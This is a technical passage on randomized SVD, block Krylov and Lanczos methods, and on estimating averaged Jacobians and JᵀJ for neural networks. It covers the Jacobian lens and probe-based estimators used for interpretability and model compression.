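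Halko and colleagues also give a simpler bound that depends only on σₖ₊₁ and the size of the matrix. Without power steps, it is 11.7 for this example, which is useless because replacing the whole Jacobian with zeros gives an error of only 1. The simpler bound is so large because it covers the worst case, in which every dropped singular value is as large as σₖ₊₁.

In practice the singular values are unknown beforehand, but a few extra JVPs can check the result. For a fresh probe ω, the part of Jω outside the span of Q's columns is the error matrix times ω. Its squared length, averaged over probes, equals the sum of the squared singular values of the error matrix. The square root of that average therefore estimates an upper limit on the error.

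Randomized SVD saves products only when a few directions are needed. With two power steps, it takes more products than computing the full matrix once k + p exceeds a sixth of the width, which happens at 683 probes for a width of 4,096. Noroozi and colleagues kept 1,536 of 2,304 directions. Randomized SVD would have needed at least 3,072 products to find that many, even without power steps or extra probes, while computing every row of the matrix takes only 2,304.

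A small error in the matrix also doesn't guarantee accurate singular vectors. Tropp and Webber (2023) state in *Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix Approximation* that each singular value is off by at most the error, but a singular vector is only guaranteed to be accurate if the error is small compared with the gap between its singular value and the nearest other one. In the example, the first gap is 0.5, so an error of 0.12 guarantees that the first right singular vector is within about 43 degrees of the true one. The second gap is only 0.17, so the same error guarantees nothing about the second vector. The leading vectors are usually much more accurate than these crude limits guarantee, but this can't be inferred from the bound on the matrix error.

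### When the singular values fall off slowly

Tropp and Webber show that plain randomized SVD can fail badly. They start with a 10,000-by-10,000 diagonal matrix whose entries decay exponentially from 1, and the method recovers the leading entries to three decimal places with 100 probes. They then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every entry. The first entry of the matrix is now 1.001, but the method estimates it as 0.270 with 100 probes and 0.779 with 1,000.

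The noise in each entry is tiny, but across 100 million entries it produces a long tail of singular values between 0 and 0.4, whose squares add up to about 400. The square of the leading singular value is about 1, so the leading direction accounts for only about 1/400 of the squared length of a typical product. Roughly, s probes capture a fraction s/(s + 400) of the leading direction. This gives 20 percent for 100 probes and 71 percent for 1,000, which is not far from the measured values.

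Power steps fix this because one step reduces a singular value of 0.4 to 0.06 and two steps reduce it to 0.01, while a value of 1 stays at 1. With 100 probes and five multiplications in total, subspace iteration estimated the first entry as 0.997.

A tail that starts close to the wanted singular values is a harder problem. Suppose the singular values at width 4,096 are 1/√j instead of 1/j. For 10 directions and 10 extra probes, the error bound without power steps is 3.6, again larger than the error from replacing the matrix with zeros. Two power steps reduce the bound to 0.40, fairly close to the best possible 0.30. But even a perfect approximation of rank 10 misses responses up to 30 percent as strong as the largest. Reducing the strongest missed response to below 10 percent takes about 100 directions, compared with 10 when the singular values are 1/j.

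Without power steps, random sampling gives a poor approximation when the singular values decay slowly. Power steps bring the approximation close to the best one. Separating individual directions whose singular values are nearly equal takes more multiplications, and the number needed grows as the gap between those values shrinks. If the whole spectrum is nearly flat, there is no small set of leading directions to find.

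### Block Krylov methods

Subspace iteration discards each set of products once it has computed the next. Block Krylov methods keep every set and search for the singular vectors in their combined span. With the same probes and the same number of multiplications, their error can't be larger than that of subspace iteration, because the combined span contains the span of the last set.

The gain comes from combining the intermediate vectors. Suppose σ₁² is 1.1 and every other squared singular value is at most 1, so the leading singular value is at least about 5 percent larger than the others. Five rounds of power iteration enlarge the leading part of a probe by a factor of 1.1⁵ = 1.6, while a part with σ² = 1 stays the same. A weighted sum of the original probe and the results of the five rounds, with positive or negative weights, multiplies each part by a polynomial of degree five in σ². The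 best choice, a Chebyshev polynomial, enlarges the leading part by a factor of 11.3 without enlarging any other part.

Musco and Musco, in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Stronger and Faster Approximate Singular Value Decomposition*, compared subspace iteration with block Krylov methods. Ignoring logarithmic factors, getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible error takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε with subspace iteration and 1/√ε with block Krylov methods. Tropp and Webber give explicit error bounds for both. For singular values 1/j, rank 10 and 20 probes, multiplying the matrix by all the probes six times (120 matrix-vector products) gives a bound of 0.118 for subspace iteration and 0.103 for block Krylov. Subspace iteration would need 240 products to get its bound below 0.103.

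On the noisy matrix, the block Krylov method estimated the first entry as 0.999 after five multiplications, and its approximation matched the best rank-100 approximation to three decimal places.

This method needs more memory than subspace iteration, because six multiplications of 20 vectors leave about 120 vectors to store instead of 40. For an activation Jacobian of width 4,096, the 120 vectors take up 2 megabytes, so there is little reason to discard them. For a matrix with a row for each of a billion weights, they would take up 480 gigabytes.

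For symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, such as the Gauss-Newton matrix, a variant of the method replaces the projection QQᵀJ with the Nyström approximation, which also has no negative eigenvalues. Tropp and Webber find that this cuts the number of multiplications in a block Krylov method by a factor of about √2.

Any method needs at least k products to find k independent directions, and more to get close to the best possible error. Among polynomials of a given degree that stay between −1 and 1 on an interval, Chebyshev polynomials grow fastest outside it. A method that only combines repeated products of its first probes therefore needs at least on the order of 1/√ε products in the worst case. Lower bounds with the same growth are also known for methods that choose every vector freely, at least when they look for a single direction. Large savings beyond block Krylov methods would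 require a favorable spectrum or known structure in the matrix.

### Checking a computed direction

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, used power iteration on small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly applying the same learned update to an internal state. The state has 99,328 numbers, so the Jacobian of one update would occupy 39 gigabytes. They ran 10 rounds of power iteration and treated the result as converged if the estimate of σ₁ had changed by less than one part in a thousand. Of the 1,100 triplets they computed, 98.6 percent met this criterion.

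They also computed the length of Jᵀu₁, where u₁ is the estimated left singular vector. This length equals σ₁ for an exact singular triplet, and it was within 1.3 percent of the estimated σ₁ in every case. They acknowledge that the other relation, Jv₁ = σ₁u₁, holds automatically because they used it to calculate u₁.

These checks support the singular value but are weak evidence about the vector. Suppose σ₂ is 98 percent of σ₁, and the computed vector is halfway between the first two right singular vectors, 45 degrees from each. The estimate of σ₁ is then 1 percent too low, and another round changes it by only 0.04 percent, well within the tolerance. The length of Jᵀu₁ differs from the estimate by 0.02 percent, so the vector passes both checks despite its 45-degree error.

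Ten rounds would only reduce the angle from 45 to about 34 degrees, and reducing it to 1 degree would take about 100 rounds. If the largest singular value is well above the others, though, ten rounds are plenty. Even if all 99,327 others were 60 percent of the largest, their directions would account for only about 0.01 percent of the vector's squared length after ten rounds from a typical random start.

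A better test compares JᵀJv with σ²v, which are equal for an exact singular vector. In the 45-degree example, they differ by 2 percent of σ². For a mix of the same two directions, a difference of 0.1 percent would put the vector within about 1.5 degrees of one of them. The test uses products that power iteration computes anyway. It can't show whether the vector belongs to the largest singular value, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation from a different random start. Using a block of several probes also gives estimates of the next singular values, and therefore of the gap.

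The Sudoku study's main results depend on the singular value. At every state the researchers examined, a change in some direction grew in the next update. In the model with attention, the median growth was about 27-fold after the model had solved the puzzle and 317-fold if it never did. When the researchers changed the state slightly along the computed vector and ran the update, the typical growth matched the estimated singular value, which confirms that the computed direction expands strongly.

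Their claim that the expanding direction changes from one update to the next depends more on the vector. They compared the output direction u₁ of one update with the input direction v₁ of the next and found a squared overlap of 0.00005. But if several singular values are nearly equal, v₁ could be any mix of their directions. u₁ could then overlap strongly with the group but hardly at all with the mix that the calculation returned. Measuring the overlap with the leading five or ten directions together would show whether this happened.

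Some applications only need the space spanned by the leading singular directions. For these, an estimate can mix two leading vectors without harm, as long as the estimated space contains both. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, moved an image generator's 65,536-dimensional starting noise in a random direction within the space of four leading right singular vectors. They also tested a single round of power iteration on FLUX.1-schnell. The resulting vector had 62 percent of its squared length along the first singular vector, an angle of about 38 degrees, and 92 percent within the space of the first four. A random vector would have 0.006 percent in that space. One round is this effective because the generator's singular values fall off rapidly.

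Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, also need only a space. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and they choose starting values for the thin matrices that should bring the model's predictions close to those of full fine-tuning. In their analysis, the choice depends on the right singular vectors of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the layer's weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, that Jacobian has 16.8 million columns. They avoid working with it by assuming that JᵀJ is a Kronecker product, which reduces the problem to an SVD of the layer's gradient, rescaled by the curvature. This matrix is only as large as the layer's weight matrix. They report faster training and better results than earlier versions of LoRA on language-understanding benchmarks. These results are evidence that the chosen space is useful, but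 not that it is close to the one the exact JᵀJ would give.

### Small singular values and the Gram matrix

There is a shortcut when a Jacobian has few rows and very many columns. *Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey et al., 2026) presents an optimizer based on such a matrix, M, with one row for each training example in a batch and one column for each weight. Each row is the gradient of one example's loss. The optimizer inverts the leading singular values of M to find the smallest weight change that reduces all the losses together.

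Randomized SVD could find these singular values, but it takes more computation as the number of directions grows, and Bright-Thonney and colleagues' version needs the whole of M in memory. For 256 examples and a billion weights, M would take a terabyte. The Gram matrix, MMᵀ, has only 256 rows and columns. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of M, and its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors. For many architectures, Bright-Thonney and colleagues can build it up during the backward pass without storing M. One VJP then gives the weight update, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many directions they keep.

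Squaring the singular values reduces accuracy. Suppose M has rows (1, 10⁻⁴, 0) and (1, 0, 10⁻⁴), so that its singular values are about 1.41 and 10⁻⁴. The diagonal entries of MMᵀ are 1 + 10⁻⁸ and the others are 1. Float32 rounds 1 + 10⁻⁸ to 1, so the computer stores a matrix of ones, whose second eigenvalue is zero. The smaller singular value is lost, even though float32 stores the entries of M accurately.

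An SVD of M in float32 can generally detect singular values down to about 10⁻⁷ of the largest, but using the Gram matrix loses those below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Values above that limit are also less accurate with the Gram matrix. For a singular value at a thousandth of the largest, the rounding error is roughly 0.01 percent with a direct SVD and 6 percent with the Gram matrix.

Rounding error in the Gram matrix hardly affects the leading singular values, so it is safe to use the matrix to find the strongest directions. The error matters more for an optimizer that divides by singular values, because the smallest ones get the most weight. The Sven algorithm sets singular values to zero when they fall below a chosen fraction of the largest. If the Gram matrix is computed in float32, that fraction should be well above 3 × 10⁻⁴. For a smaller fraction, the software should compute the Gram matrix in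 64-bit arithmetic.

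## Averaging Jacobians over many texts

An activation Jacobian describes how the network responds in one text. In another text, a change along the same direction may have a stronger, weaker or opposite effect. To find directions that describe the model in general, researchers combine the Jacobians from many texts, and the directions they find depend on how they combine them.

### The mean of J and the mean of JᵀJ

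Suppose a Jacobian has diagonal entries 3 and 1 in one text and −3 and 1 in another, with zeros elsewhere. In both texts, the network responds three times as strongly to the first coordinate as to the second. The mean of the two Jacobians has diagonal entries 0 and 1. The strongest direction is missing from the mean because its opposite effects in the two texts cancel.

JᵀJ has diagonal entries 9 and 1 in both texts, so its mean does too. For a small change v, vᵀJᵀJv is the squared length of the response Jv. Each eigenvalue of the mean of JᵀJ is therefore the average squared response to a unit change along its eigenvector, so the eigenvalues rank these input directions by average squared response. Their square roots, here 3 and 1, are the root-mean-square responses.

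With J̄ for the mean Jacobian, the two averages are related by

mean of JᵀJ = J̄ᵀJ̄ + mean of (J − J̄)ᵀ(J − J̄).

The last term measures how much the Jacobians vary between texts. In the example, its diagonal entries are 9 and 0, so all of the response along the first coordinate comes from this variation.

The mean of JᵀJ keeps the strength of each response but loses its direction in the output. It suits tasks such as compression, where the aim is to find what can safely change. A readout that translates activations into words also requires the output direction, so it has to use J̄, even though responses in opposing directions cancel in that average.

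Averaging can change a spectrum even when nothing cancels. If two texts have diagonal Jacobians with entries (3, 1) and (1, 3), both Jacobians have singular values 3 and 1, but their mean has singular values 2 and 2. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends this example to any number of dimensions, using matrices that have the same exponentially decaying singular values assigned in random order to a fixed set of directions. The spectrum of the mean becomes flat as the number of matrices grows.

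### How the Jacobian lens works

The best-known use of J̄ is the Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For an activation h at layer ℓ, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄_ℓ h)).

Here J̄_ℓ is the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at layer ℓ, averaged over texts, over positions t of the activation, and over positions t′ ≥ t of the final stream. norm is the model's final normalization, and W_U is the matrix that turns the normalized result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over contexts.

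The lens refines an older readout, the logit lens, which applies W_U directly to the intermediate activation. This is equivalent to replacing J̄_ℓ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens, also older, trains a linear map and a constant vector for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues give pseudocode for J̄_ℓ, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and keep the residual stream at every layer and position.
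2. For coordinate i of the final residual stream, start a backward pass with a 1 in that coordinate at every position and zeros elsewhere.
3. At each layer, average the resulting gradients over positions. This gives row i of the text's matrix for that layer.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates, then average the matrices over texts.

One backward pass thus produces a row of every layer's Jacobian. It also covers every pair of positions, because the gradient at position t is the sum of the effects on all positions from t onward. Each text takes d backward passes, regardless of its length or the number of layers in the model, though longer texts make each pass slower.

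The pseudocode adds the effects on later positions, while the formula in the paper averages them. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the two matrices differ only by a factor of (T + 1)/2 for texts of T tokens, or 64.5 for 128 tokens, which the final normalization removes. But if the average over later positions is taken separately for each earlier position t, the results differ. Early positions have more influence in the pseudocode, because the first of 128 positions contributes 128 effects and the last contributes one.

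### How many texts the lens needs

The standard recipe uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data. At a width of 4,096, this takes the four million backward passes counted earlier. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in its next token. For example, a model that has to calculate 3² − 2 without writing out the steps should represent "nine" before "seven". Their score measures how high the lens ranks the intermediate concept among all tokens.

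With only 10 sequences, the Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved its score modestly. At width 4,096, 10 sequences take about 41,000 backward passes. The lens scores measure only the top of a ranked list, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of the whole matrix. Directions with small singular values could need far more text.

*JLence*, an independent reproduction of the lens, found that readouts from the earliest useful layers were noisy when it used only a small set of texts. On an Apple M3 Max laptop, computing the full matrices from a small amount of text took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 20 minutes for one with 9 billion.

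Gurnee and colleagues also tried many variations of the recipe:

- They stopped at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because the last block sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readout. This became the default for Sonnet 4.5, although the formula and the pseudocode name the final layer.
- They held attention patterns fixed, so that a change in the activation altered what information attention moved but not where it looked.
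- They counted only effects at the same position, or only effects at later ones.
- They took the median of each matrix entry over texts instead of the mean, and excluded texts or positions with unusually large values.
- They left out the first few tokens of each text, and positions whose next token was not a letter or number.

The results were fairly consistent. Stopping at the second-to-last layer and taking the mean recovered slightly more intermediate concepts. Fixing the attention patterns could make interventions along the lens directions more effective. A later section covers this kind of test.

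### Multiplying by the mean without forming it

We can multiply the mean Jacobian J̄ by a vector v without forming J̄, since J̄v is the average of Jv over texts. *JLence* applies this to single activations. For each text, its code shifts the residual stream at every position of a layer by a small multiple of the same vector and takes a central difference of the summed final residual streams. This takes two forward passes per text instead of d backward passes.

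In one test, the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. On Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" as the top token by layer 25, while the logit lens produced noise until layer 31.

As with Hessian products, rounding error dominates when the step is too small. On Gemma-2-9B, the error was 0.5 percent with a step of 0.1, 7 percent with 0.01 and 33 percent with 0.001. A step of 0.01 was large enough for the smaller models.

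Reverse mode computes vector-Jacobian products. If we start a backward pass with one token's row of W_U and average the results over texts, we get the direction in the activation that promotes that token. Each direction takes one backward pass per text.

Randomized SVD can use both products to find the leading singular directions of J̄. In the earlier example with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, two power steps took 120 products, so 1,000 texts would take 120,000 passes instead of 4.1 million. Every text has to use the same probes, because averaging Jv over the texts gives J̄v only if v is the same for all of them.

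### Fresh random probes for the mean Jacobian

A different way to save passes is to use a new random probe for each text. Draw a vector c with d independent, normally distributed entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and run a backward pass from it to get Jᵀc. Then form the matrix

c(Jᵀc)ᵀ = ccᵀJ.

The diagonal entries of ccᵀ are squares with mean 1, and the other entries are products of independent numbers with mean 0. The mean of ccᵀ is therefore the identity, and the mean of ccᵀJ is J, so a single backward pass gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the full matrix.

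To calculate the noise, we need the mean of (ccᵀ − I)², which is the mean of |c|²ccᵀ minus I. A diagonal entry of |c|²ccᵀ has mean 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2, because the fourth power of a standard normal number averages 3. The entries off the diagonal average 0. The mean of (ccᵀ − I)² is therefore (d + 1)I. Let ‖J‖² stand for the sum of the squared entries of J. With K independent probes, the expected squared error, as a fraction of ‖J‖², is

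(d + 1)/K.

At a width of 4,096, 4,096 random probes give an error about as large as the matrix itself, and reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 410,000. One backward pass from each of the 4,096 coordinate directions gives the matrix exactly, so random probing is of no use for a single full matrix.

With many texts, the noise averages out over the texts as well as over the probes. Call the Jacobian of a text J, already averaged over its positions, and let R be the mean of ‖J‖² divided by ‖J̄‖². If all texts have the same Jacobian, R is 1. Variation between texts raises it, and in the example with entries 3 and −3 it is 10. For N independent texts with K fresh probes each, the expected squared relative error is

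[(R − 1) + (d + 1)R/K] / N.

The R − 1 term comes from the choice of texts and would remain even if we computed every text's Jacobian exactly. The other term is probe noise. It also has a factor of R, because the noise depends on the size of the individual Jacobians, while we measure the error relative to the size of their mean.

With 1,000 texts and one probe each, the squared relative error is at least 4.1, so the estimate is useless. With a million texts, it can be as low as 0.0041, which is a relative error of 6.4 percent. The million-text estimate takes a million backward passes, while computing every text's Jacobian exactly would take 4.1 billion.

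That comparison flatters the method, however. A million passes would also be enough to compute exact Jacobians for 244 texts, and the exact method has the smaller expected error at every value of R:

| R | Exact Jacobians, 244 texts | One probe each, 1,000,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 19% | 20% |

The gap narrows as the texts become more varied, but it never reverses. Each new text also needs its own forward pass, which the exact method can reuse for all d backward passes. To estimate the whole of J̄, it is better to compute exact Jacobians for fewer texts.

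If R were 10 for a language model, the formula would give an error of 95 percent for the average of exact Jacobians from 10 texts. Given the result with 10 prompts, either R is much smaller for Sonnet 4.5, or the top of the lens's ranked list can tolerate large errors in the matrix. Anyone who has already computed the individual Jacobians could easily measure R.

### Why probes work better for JᵀJ

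The same backward passes estimate the mean of JᵀJ much more efficiently. With g = Jᵀc, the mean of ggᵀ is JᵀJ. For a single Jacobian and K probes, the expected squared relative error is (r + 1)/K, where

r = (Σσⱼ²)² / Σσⱼ⁴.

This number measures how many directions share the response. It equals d if all singular values are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero.

For singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, r is 2.5, so 350 probes reduce the error to 10 percent at any width. If the singular values fall off as 1/√j instead, r is 48 at width 4,096. The same accuracy then takes about 4,900 probes, more than the 4,096 passes needed to compute the exact matrix.

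If r is 2.5 for every text, using fresh probes on new texts gives a smaller error than computing exact matrices for fewer texts, unless JᵀJ is almost identical from one text to the next. When a few directions dominate the response, most passes in an exact calculation go to directions that hardly affect the average.

*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) uses this estimator to measure how different two images look to people. The method starts from DINOv2-S, a trained vision model that represents each patch of an image with 384 numbers, and finds the directions in this 384-dimensional space that most affect the model's final summary of the image. With four crops from each of 100 images and eight probes per crop, this took 3,200 backward passes and about 35 seconds on one GPU. Computing the exact matrices for the same crops would take 153,600 passes.

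The leading 64 eigenvectors accounted for 76.5 percent of the total average response. New crops and probes gave nearly the same 64-dimensional space, with an overlap of 0.962, which is evidence that the space is stable, though individual eigenvectors within it could still differ. Saini and colleagues also call their result a "Jacobian lens", but they compute it from the mean of JᵀJ, and it doesn't translate activations into words.

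### Avoiding a backward pass for every vocabulary entry

A language model has an output for every vocabulary entry at every position, so computing the exact mean of JᵀJ takes far more computation. The compression method in *Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) needs this matrix. It replaces each weight matrix with a product of two smaller ones, chosen to change the model's token scores as little as possible. For a given layer, J is now the derivative of all later token scores with respect to the layer's output at one position.

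Llama 2-7B has 32,000 vocabulary entries, so computing the matrix directly for a text of 2,048 tokens would take 66 million backward passes, one for each entry at each position. Kalle and colleagues reduce this to 64 passes in three steps.

The first step is exact. The token scores are W_U times the final hidden state, so JᵀJ equals HᵀW_UᵀW_U H, where H is the derivative of the final hidden state. The product W_UᵀW_U is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and is computed once. This reduces the backward passes per position from 32,000 to 4,096, for a total of 8.4 million.

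Next, they draw a vector ψ with a random +1 or −1 for each vocabulary entry and compute z = W_Uᵀψ. Because the mean of ψψᵀ is the identity, the mean of zzᵀ is W_UᵀW_U. A single backward pass from z therefore samples the whole vocabulary.

Finally, they start the backward pass from all positions together and multiply z by an independent random sign at each one. They need the signs because the goal is a sum of squares. Suppose a change in the layer's output shifts the probed score by 3 at one later position and by −3 at another. The sum of squares is 18, but without signs the two effects would add to 0. With random signs the total is 0 half the time and ±6 the other half, so its square averages 18. The Jacobian lens doesn't need the signs because it is defined using the plain sum.

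The standard setting uses 64 probes for each of 256 sequences. For Llama 3-8B, these 16,384 backward passes took about an hour on one H200 GPU. Each pass returns a gradient at every position of the text, so one probe gives 2,048 samples, although they are not independent.

Kalle and colleagues checked the estimator on Pythia-410M, which is small enough to compute the exact matrix. They reduced the compressed layers to 80 percent of their original weights and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 29.0 with the exact matrix, 29.6 with random signs and 29.8 without signs, compared with 15.8 for the uncompressed model. The exact matrix did best of the three, as expected, and random signs removed only about a quarter of the gap between it and the estimate without signs.

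The estimate was also stable on Llama 2-7B. Drawing new probes and signs gave perplexities between 7.49 and 7.55, about the same spread as choosing new texts. Raising the number of probes from 64 to 256 changed perplexity by at most 0.03. These tests measure whether the matrix is accurate enough for compression, which requires less accuracy than estimating eigenvectors. The method also blends the matrix with a multiple of the identity at a weight of 30 percent before using it, which reduces the effect of probe noise.

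A small change lets the same procedure estimate the Fisher matrix for the layer's outputs. Kalle and colleagues draw a token from the model's predicted distribution at each position instead of drawing random signs over the vocabulary. The probe is that token's row of W_U minus the average row, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The probe has mean zero and the draws at different positions are independent, so the cross terms average to zero without extra signs.

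### Growth and coherence

Probes and exact passes only differ in how they compute an average. What the average means for the Jacobian lens is a separate question, and Ostrow and colleagues answer it by splitting the length of J̄v into three factors. For an input direction v of length 1,

|J̄v| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

A context is a text together with a position in it. The growth a(v) is the average length of the response over all contexts and later positions. Averaging the response over the later positions in one context gives that context's mean response. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the average length of these mean responses divided by a(v). It is 1 if the response has the same direction at all later positions within each context, and 0 if the responses at different positions cancel. The context coherence ρ_c(v) measures agreement between contexts in the same way, as the length of the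 overall mean response divided by the average length of the contexts' mean responses.

In the example with entries 3 and −3, the first coordinate has growth 3 but context coherence 0. The second has growth 1 and is fully coherent, so it is the leading singular direction of the mean Jacobian. In general, the leading right singular vector is the direction with the largest product of the three factors.

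This is an identity because the denominators cancel, so no experiment could contradict it. Experiments can, however, test whether the factors predict which features appear in a trained network. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on sequences that depended on three hidden variables. They could raise or lower one factor at a time by changing how the variables behaved.

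When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the singular vectors of J̄ matched them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in how fast they moved around a ring of eight states, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. In a third experiment, a token's meaning depended on the token before it. The predicted order held again, but the transformers showed much higher context coherence than predicted for the variable that should have had none.

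The theory also explains some observations about large models. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, and "orange" appeared in the lens. A thought that persists over many positions should have high lag coherence. They also found that combinations of up to about 25 token directions from the lens accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance of activations. The theory is compatible with this share, and would be equally compatible with a much larger one, because none of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along a direction.

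Ostrow and colleagues compared the spectra of mean and individual Jacobians in actual language models. They computed 768 exact Jacobians in each of four models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B), using 96 texts that ranged from poems to Python code. Each matrix connected the middle of the model to its last block, one token later. In a two-dimensional summary of the top 100 singular values, the mean Jacobian lay apart from the individual ones in all four models. The leading singular vectors differed as well.

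The spectrum of J̄ is therefore a poor guide to how the network behaves in any particular text. This result doesn't show that coherence is the reason, because the coherence factors were measured only in the small transformers. Measuring them in a large model would take little compute. A JVP from one position gives the responses at all later positions, so 1,000 contexts would take 1,000 JVPs for each direction.

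### The mean as a linear prediction

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret J̄ as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's future states. Let f(h) be the average final residual stream, from the current position onward, that follows an activation h. The matrix that best predicts f(h) by least squares is

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

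W* equals the average derivative of f if h has a normal distribution, by Stein's lemma. For example, if f(h) = h³ and h is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is the mean of 3h², which is 3. The least-squares slope is the mean of h⁴ divided by the mean of h², which is also 3 if h is normal. But if h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, f(h) equals h at both points, so the least-squares slope is 1 while the average derivative is still 3.

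Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian. Some coordinates have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Yan and colleagues had already allowed for this in the paper under criticism. They derive an exact formula for the gap between W* and the average derivative. The gap is zero for Gaussian activations and otherwise depends on how the shape of the distribution relates to f. They report that on Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the error from treating f as linear shrink toward the output, which they use to explain why the lens fails in early layers. The objection therefore mainly limits the account to later layers rather than refuting it. How well the account works in those layers depends on the size of the gap, which is hard to calculate because it involves the probability density of activations with thousands of coordinates.

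Even if the activations were Gaussian, J̄ could differ from W*, because the final residual stream also depends on activations at other positions, which are correlated with h. A least-squares fit uses those correlations, while the Jacobian holds the other activations fixed. Suppose the output copies an activation c from an earlier position, and c always equals h. The least-squares slope is 1, but the derivative with respect to h is 0 because changing h alone doesn't affect the output. If h and c are jointly Gaussian, W* equals the average derivative with respect to h plus a term that comes from the correlation between h and c.

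The comparison of lenses by Gurnee and colleagues is some evidence that this difference matters. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was worse than both older lenses at matching the model's next-token predictions. This evidence is indirect because W* would predict an average of future states, not the next token, and because the Jacobian lens also leaves out the constant term of a least-squares fit. A direct test would fit W* by regression on the same texts and compare it with J̄ at each layer.

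Yan and colleagues also found that, among the pairs of positions contributing to the mean in Qwen3-8B, a small share had most of the total squared size. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself, and others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Ostrow and colleagues start their average one token later, so their formulas omit the effects of a position on itself. The three-factor identity would still hold if these effects were included.

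If most pairs mainly add noise, dropping them should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intended intermediate concept was among the lens's top 10 tokens. Using only the 20 percent of pairs with the largest Jacobians raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, but using only the top 1 percent lowered it to 16.5. Removing the effects of positions on themselves gave 15.0, and keeping only those effects gave 17.1, so effects within and between positions both contributed. The gain from using the top 20 percent was clear on multilingual prompts but absent on prompts that required several steps of reasoning, and the result comes from one model and 200 texts.

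## Lanczos iteration and the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues

Randomized SVD finds the leading directions of a matrix. Researchers often also want the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues, including how quickly they fall toward zero and how many are negative. Lanczos iteration, which Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950, estimates both the leading directions and the distribution from Hessian-vector products. It is a Krylov method that starts from a single vector and uses the Hessian's symmetry to reduce the arithmetic.

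### Two steps on a small matrix

Lanczos iteration starts from a vector q₁ of length 1. Each step multiplies the latest vector by H, removes the parts that lie along earlier vectors, and rescales the remainder to length 1 to get the next vector. Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, gives the recurrence, which in this numbering is

Hqⱼ = βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁ + αⱼqⱼ + βⱼqⱼ₊₁.

Here αⱼ is the dot product of qⱼ and Hqⱼ, and βⱼ is the length of the remainder. Only two earlier vectors appear because H is symmetric. The component of Hqⱼ along an older vector qᵢ equals the component of Hqᵢ along qⱼ, which is zero when i < j − 1 because Hqᵢ contains no vector later than qᵢ₊₁.

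After m steps, the α values form the diagonal of a small matrix T, and the β values fill the positions next to it. The eigenvalues of T are the Ritz values. The weight of each Ritz value is the squared first entry of the corresponding unit-length eigenvector of T.

Let H be diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 0, and let q₁ be (1, 1, 1)/√3. Then Hq₁ is (4, 1, 0)/√3, so α₁ = 5/3. Subtracting α₁q₁ leaves (7, −2, −5)/(3√3), which has length β₁ = 1.70, so q₂ is (7, −2, −5)/√78. The second step gives α₂ = 200/78 = 2.56, and T has rows (1.67, 1.70) and (1.70, 2.56). Its eigenvalues are 3.87 and 0.36, with weights 0.37 and 0.63.

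The larger Ritz value is already close to 4. The smaller one lies between the eigenvalues 0 and 1 and represents both. Multiplying the weights by 3, the size of the matrix, gives estimates of 1.1 eigenvalues near 3.87 and 1.9 near 0.36. A third step would give 4, 1 and 0 exactly, each with weight 1/3.

### What the weights mean

After m steps, the weighted Ritz values match the averages of the first 2m − 1 powers of the eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues have mean 5/3, mean square 17/3 and mean cube 65/3, and the two weighted Ritz values from two steps reproduce all three. They give an average fourth power of 83.8, while the true value is 85.7. The weighted Ritz values form a Gaussian quadrature rule, which is the approximation of a distribution by m weighted points that matches the most powers.

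The starting vector determines how much weight each eigenvalue gets. In the example, it had equal components along all three eigenvectors. We don't know a Hessian's eigenvectors, but a random vector of length 1 has an expected squared component of 1/P along each of the P eigenvectors. A Ritz value's weight times P therefore estimates how many eigenvalues it represents.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature runs Lanczos from one or more random probes and averages the resulting distributions. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) traces the method back to a 1996 paper by Bai, Fahey and Golub. According to *Make the most of what you have* (2025), the same quadrature rule can be reused to estimate the sum of f(λ) over all eigenvalues λ for any number of functions f.

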